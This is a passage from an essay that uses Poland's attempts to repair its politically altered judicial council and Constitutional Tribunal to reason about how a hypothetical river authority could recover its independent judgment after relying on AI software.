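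That may often be true, but one of Hartzog and Silbey's examples suggests that institutions can resist. When commercial legal databases offered law schools cheap access in return for training students on their platforms, the schools built free public databases instead. Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI rarely produces truly original ideas is also out of date. But more capable AI could make the loss of expertise worse, since employers would have less reason to train beginners.

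### Poland's attempt to repair its courts

Poland has spent three years trying to repair courts that politicians had altered. Its National Council of the Judiciary nominates the country's judges. Judges used to choose most of the council's members, but in 2017 and 2018 the governing Law and Justice party (PiS) gave that choice to politicians, as Notes From Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026) recounts. Poland's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the council was no longer impartial and independent, but around 3,000 judges owe their posts to it.

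PiS lost power in late 2023, and a new government under Donald Tusk promised to restore the courts' independence. That could have meant several things:

| What to restore | What Poland would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The judges of 2017 | Remove everyone the altered council had nominated | Some courts would lose most of their judges |
| The judges Poland would otherwise have had | Appoint whoever an independent council would have chosen | Nobody knows who would have applied or won |
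| An independent way of choosing judges | Reform the council and let it choose again | Both political camps would have to accept the new council |

The first row is the starting-state baseline and the second is the inaction baseline. The government's bill came closest to the third row. According to *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026), in the major Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the bill would have declared the old council's nominations void and rerun every competition before a lawful council. It would also have sorted the judges into categories with different consequences. Rerunning the competitions, like showing Leah the missing replies, would have repeated the process properly instead of guessing how it would have turned out.

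To do this, the government needed help from bodies that were themselves part of the dispute. The lower house passed the bill in October 2026 by 231 votes to 200, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm za ustawą praworządnościową. Reforma Żurka skazana na weto Karola Nawrockiego* (2026). That was well short of the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto. President Karol Nawrocki, who had won office with PiS's support, vetoed the bill on 30 November. He objected that it would divide judges into better and worse ones and undermine the president's power to appoint them.

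The council's membership had changed by then, without a new law. The old members' terms ran out in May 2026, and the lower house elected 15 new ones. But the governing coalition had put forward 13 of them, according to Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026). Parliament still chose the members, so a future majority could replace them.

The Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether laws are constitutional, was in even worse trouble. Parliament elects its judges and the president swears them in. ABC News' *What to know about the crisis around Poland's Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) reports that President Nawrocki refused to swear in a judge who would have given those unfriendly to PiS a majority, so the judges elected in 2026 took their oath in parliament. On 30 October, while riot police surrounded the building, they announced the suspension of the Tribunal's chief justice, a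 PiS appointee, who called it a coup. Notes From Poland's *Polish deputy PM proposes "constitutional reset" to resolve crisis around top court* (2026) reports that eight new judges are on one side and the chief justice and six others are on the other. Each camp rejects some of the other's judges, so a majority vote could not settle who belonged on the Tribunal.

It was also unclear which earlier state of the Tribunal to restore. Euronews' *Poland's Constitutional Tribunal crisis explained* (2026) traces the dispute to 2015, when PiS and its main rival clashed over five judges. That year the Tribunal held that the outgoing parliament was entitled to fill three of those seats but not the other two. Returning to the Tribunal as it stood just before PiS took office would therefore also restore two improper appointments.

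### What outsiders could do

Courts outside Poland could judge these changes without depending on either camp. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that the council was no longer independent of the government and parliament. In *Wałęsa v. Poland* (2023), it ordered Poland to fix how it appoints judges. The EU's Court of Justice found that the Constitutional Tribunal was no longer impartial. In late November 2026, the human rights court announced that it would resume work on similar complaints. Rzeczpospolita reports that these could cost Poland up to 200 million złoty in compensation.

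These rulings made it much harder to dismiss the complaint as one party's opinion. But the European courts can't appoint or remove Polish judges, so they could only penalize inaction, not make the repair themselves.

In October 2024 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommended that Poland not cancel all the appointments at once by statute. It wanted the judges' individual circumstances assessed, though it accepted that judges in similar positions could be grouped. It also wanted judges to be able to appeal to a court. The vetoed bill partly followed this advice by creating categories, but it still cancelled the nominations by statute.

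Cancelling every appointment would have treated very different people alike. Some experienced judges had accepted promotion from a council they knew to be compromised, while some young lawyers had no other way to become judges. Marek Antas, a judge who leads an association of graduates of Poland's school for judges, told Rzeczpospolita that in some courts up to 90% of the judges took office after 2017. He said that removing or demoting them would paralyse those courts and delay hundreds of thousands of cases or more. People have also divorced, inherited and gone to prison because of these judges' rulings, and cancelling the rulings would disrupt the lives they have built since.

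Delay also does harm. Jacek Tylewicz, a judge who speaks for the judges' association Themis, called the veto disastrous because it preserves an unconstitutional situation in which litigants keep challenging rulings. Even Antas, who welcomed the veto, thinks Poland has to deal with the flawed appointments somehow. The two disagree about how much of the court system to put at risk in doing so.

By early December 2026 the question was still open. Rzeczpospolita's *Nie tylko marszałek Czarzasty. KRS szykuje swoje skargi do TK* (2026) reports that the new council may ask the Constitutional Tribunal to strike down the PiS-era laws. But the constitutional lawyer Tomasz Zalasiński points out that the Tribunal can remove laws but not write new ones, so parliament and the president would still have to agree on a replacement.

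Deputy prime minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz has proposed getting around the dispute over the Tribunal by removing all its judges and requiring both the president and 60% of members of parliament to approve each new one. The camps would have to agree on future judges, but not on who had been right since 2015. The plan would also require amending the constitution, which Poland has done only twice since 1997.

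### Where the comparison with AI holds

Some of Poland's problems would probably recur with AI. Each year that repair is delayed adds more decisions that people rely on and more staff trained under the altered system. The bodies that must approve a repair may be among those that need it. Anyone who bypasses them can look as lawless as the people who caused the damage. Maciej Nowicki of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights told the Associated Press that the legal basis for suspending the chief justice was doubtful, though he thought a complete reset of the Tribunal might be necessary.

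In other ways Poland had it easier. The people repairing its courts knew which laws had changed the council and when, and could list the judges it had nominated. An authority might adopt AI one task at a time, with no vote and no date after which its decisions became suspect. Poland also had a constitution from 1997 that set out the council's role, and in 2022 the Supreme Court found that the council no longer matched that description. The river authority might have only a statute requiring it to protect the river. The wording would be the same as before the AI arrived, but the staff might now interpret it differently.

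Poland could also turn to foreign courts that PiS hadn't altered. But if courts everywhere used the same few AI models, a foreign court might share the standard it was supposed to check. Poland's large opposition never accepted the changes, whereas most of an authority's staff might be glad that software now writes their reports.

An authority could replace its AI software more easily than it could remove a judge, who has a career and constitutional protection against dismissal. If it had kept good records, it could also rerun old cases with different software or none. The staff who learned from the old software would remain and need retraining.

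### Restoring decisions or restoring the ability to decide

The town could repair its river authority by restoring the authority's former decisions, such as the pollution limits that applied before the AI. Or it could restore the authority's ability to make and revise decisions, and let it set the limits again. The second approach would mean training inspectors to assess damage without the AI, giving them measurements the AI didn't supply, and letting residents challenge the results. The authority might then return to its old limits, keep the new ones or choose others.

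The second approach avoids much of the baseline problem, because nobody has to work out what limits the authority would have set without the AI, or freeze the ones it had before. If scientists have since discovered that the old limits were too lax, the authority can take that into account. Outsiders also have less to judge, since they can check whether inspectors are able to do their job without deciding how much fish are worth.

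It still needs a standard for being able to decide. Copying the old authority, with its 20 inspectors and old procedures, would only apply the starting-state baseline to the organisation instead of its decisions. Testing what the authority can do is better. Inspectors could work without the AI on a random sample of cases and give reasons for their conclusions. An auditor could also plant errors in the AI's reports to see whether inspectors catch them, as with tired raters.

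The standard of lawfulness that Kazeev and Phan propose for AI could be another test, because outsiders don't have to decide whether rules are just to check whether officials apply them predictably and impersonally. This test would catch an inspector who takes bribes. But software that consistently ignored dead fish would pass, so the authority also has to show that it can notice a bad rule and change it.

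Even these tests can't remove every dispute about values, because people who agree that an institution should be able to judge may still disagree about who should control it. In Poland, both camps said they wanted independent courts. Critics of PiS thought judges should choose most of the council's members, to protect it from politicians. PiS thought elected politicians should choose them, to stop judges from becoming a closed group that answers to nobody.

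The town also can't easily judge the repair by its results. Suppose the retrained inspectors look at independent measurements, listen to residents and again decide that dead fish don't matter. If the town treats this as proof that the repair failed, it is restoring the old decision rather than the inspectors' ability to decide. If it accepts the result, it may be accepting what the AI taught residents to want. Restoring the ability to decide therefore works best when the AI has changed the institution but not the people it serves. Residents can use a working authority to protect the fish, but they can also use it to approve the pollution if they no longer care.

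The two approaches can also conflict, as they did in Poland. Cancelling tainted appointments might make the courts more independent, but it could leave some of them with too few judges to hear cases. Reappointing judges a few at a time would keep the courts working but leave some contested judges in office longer.

The town also can't set aside all its former decisions while it rebuilds the authority. Some limit has to apply to the chemical plant in the meantime, and choosing between the old limit and the new one means choosing a baseline, if only for a year or two. The stricter limit may be better if the plant can stay in business under it, because the authority can relax a limit later but may not be able to bring back the fish.
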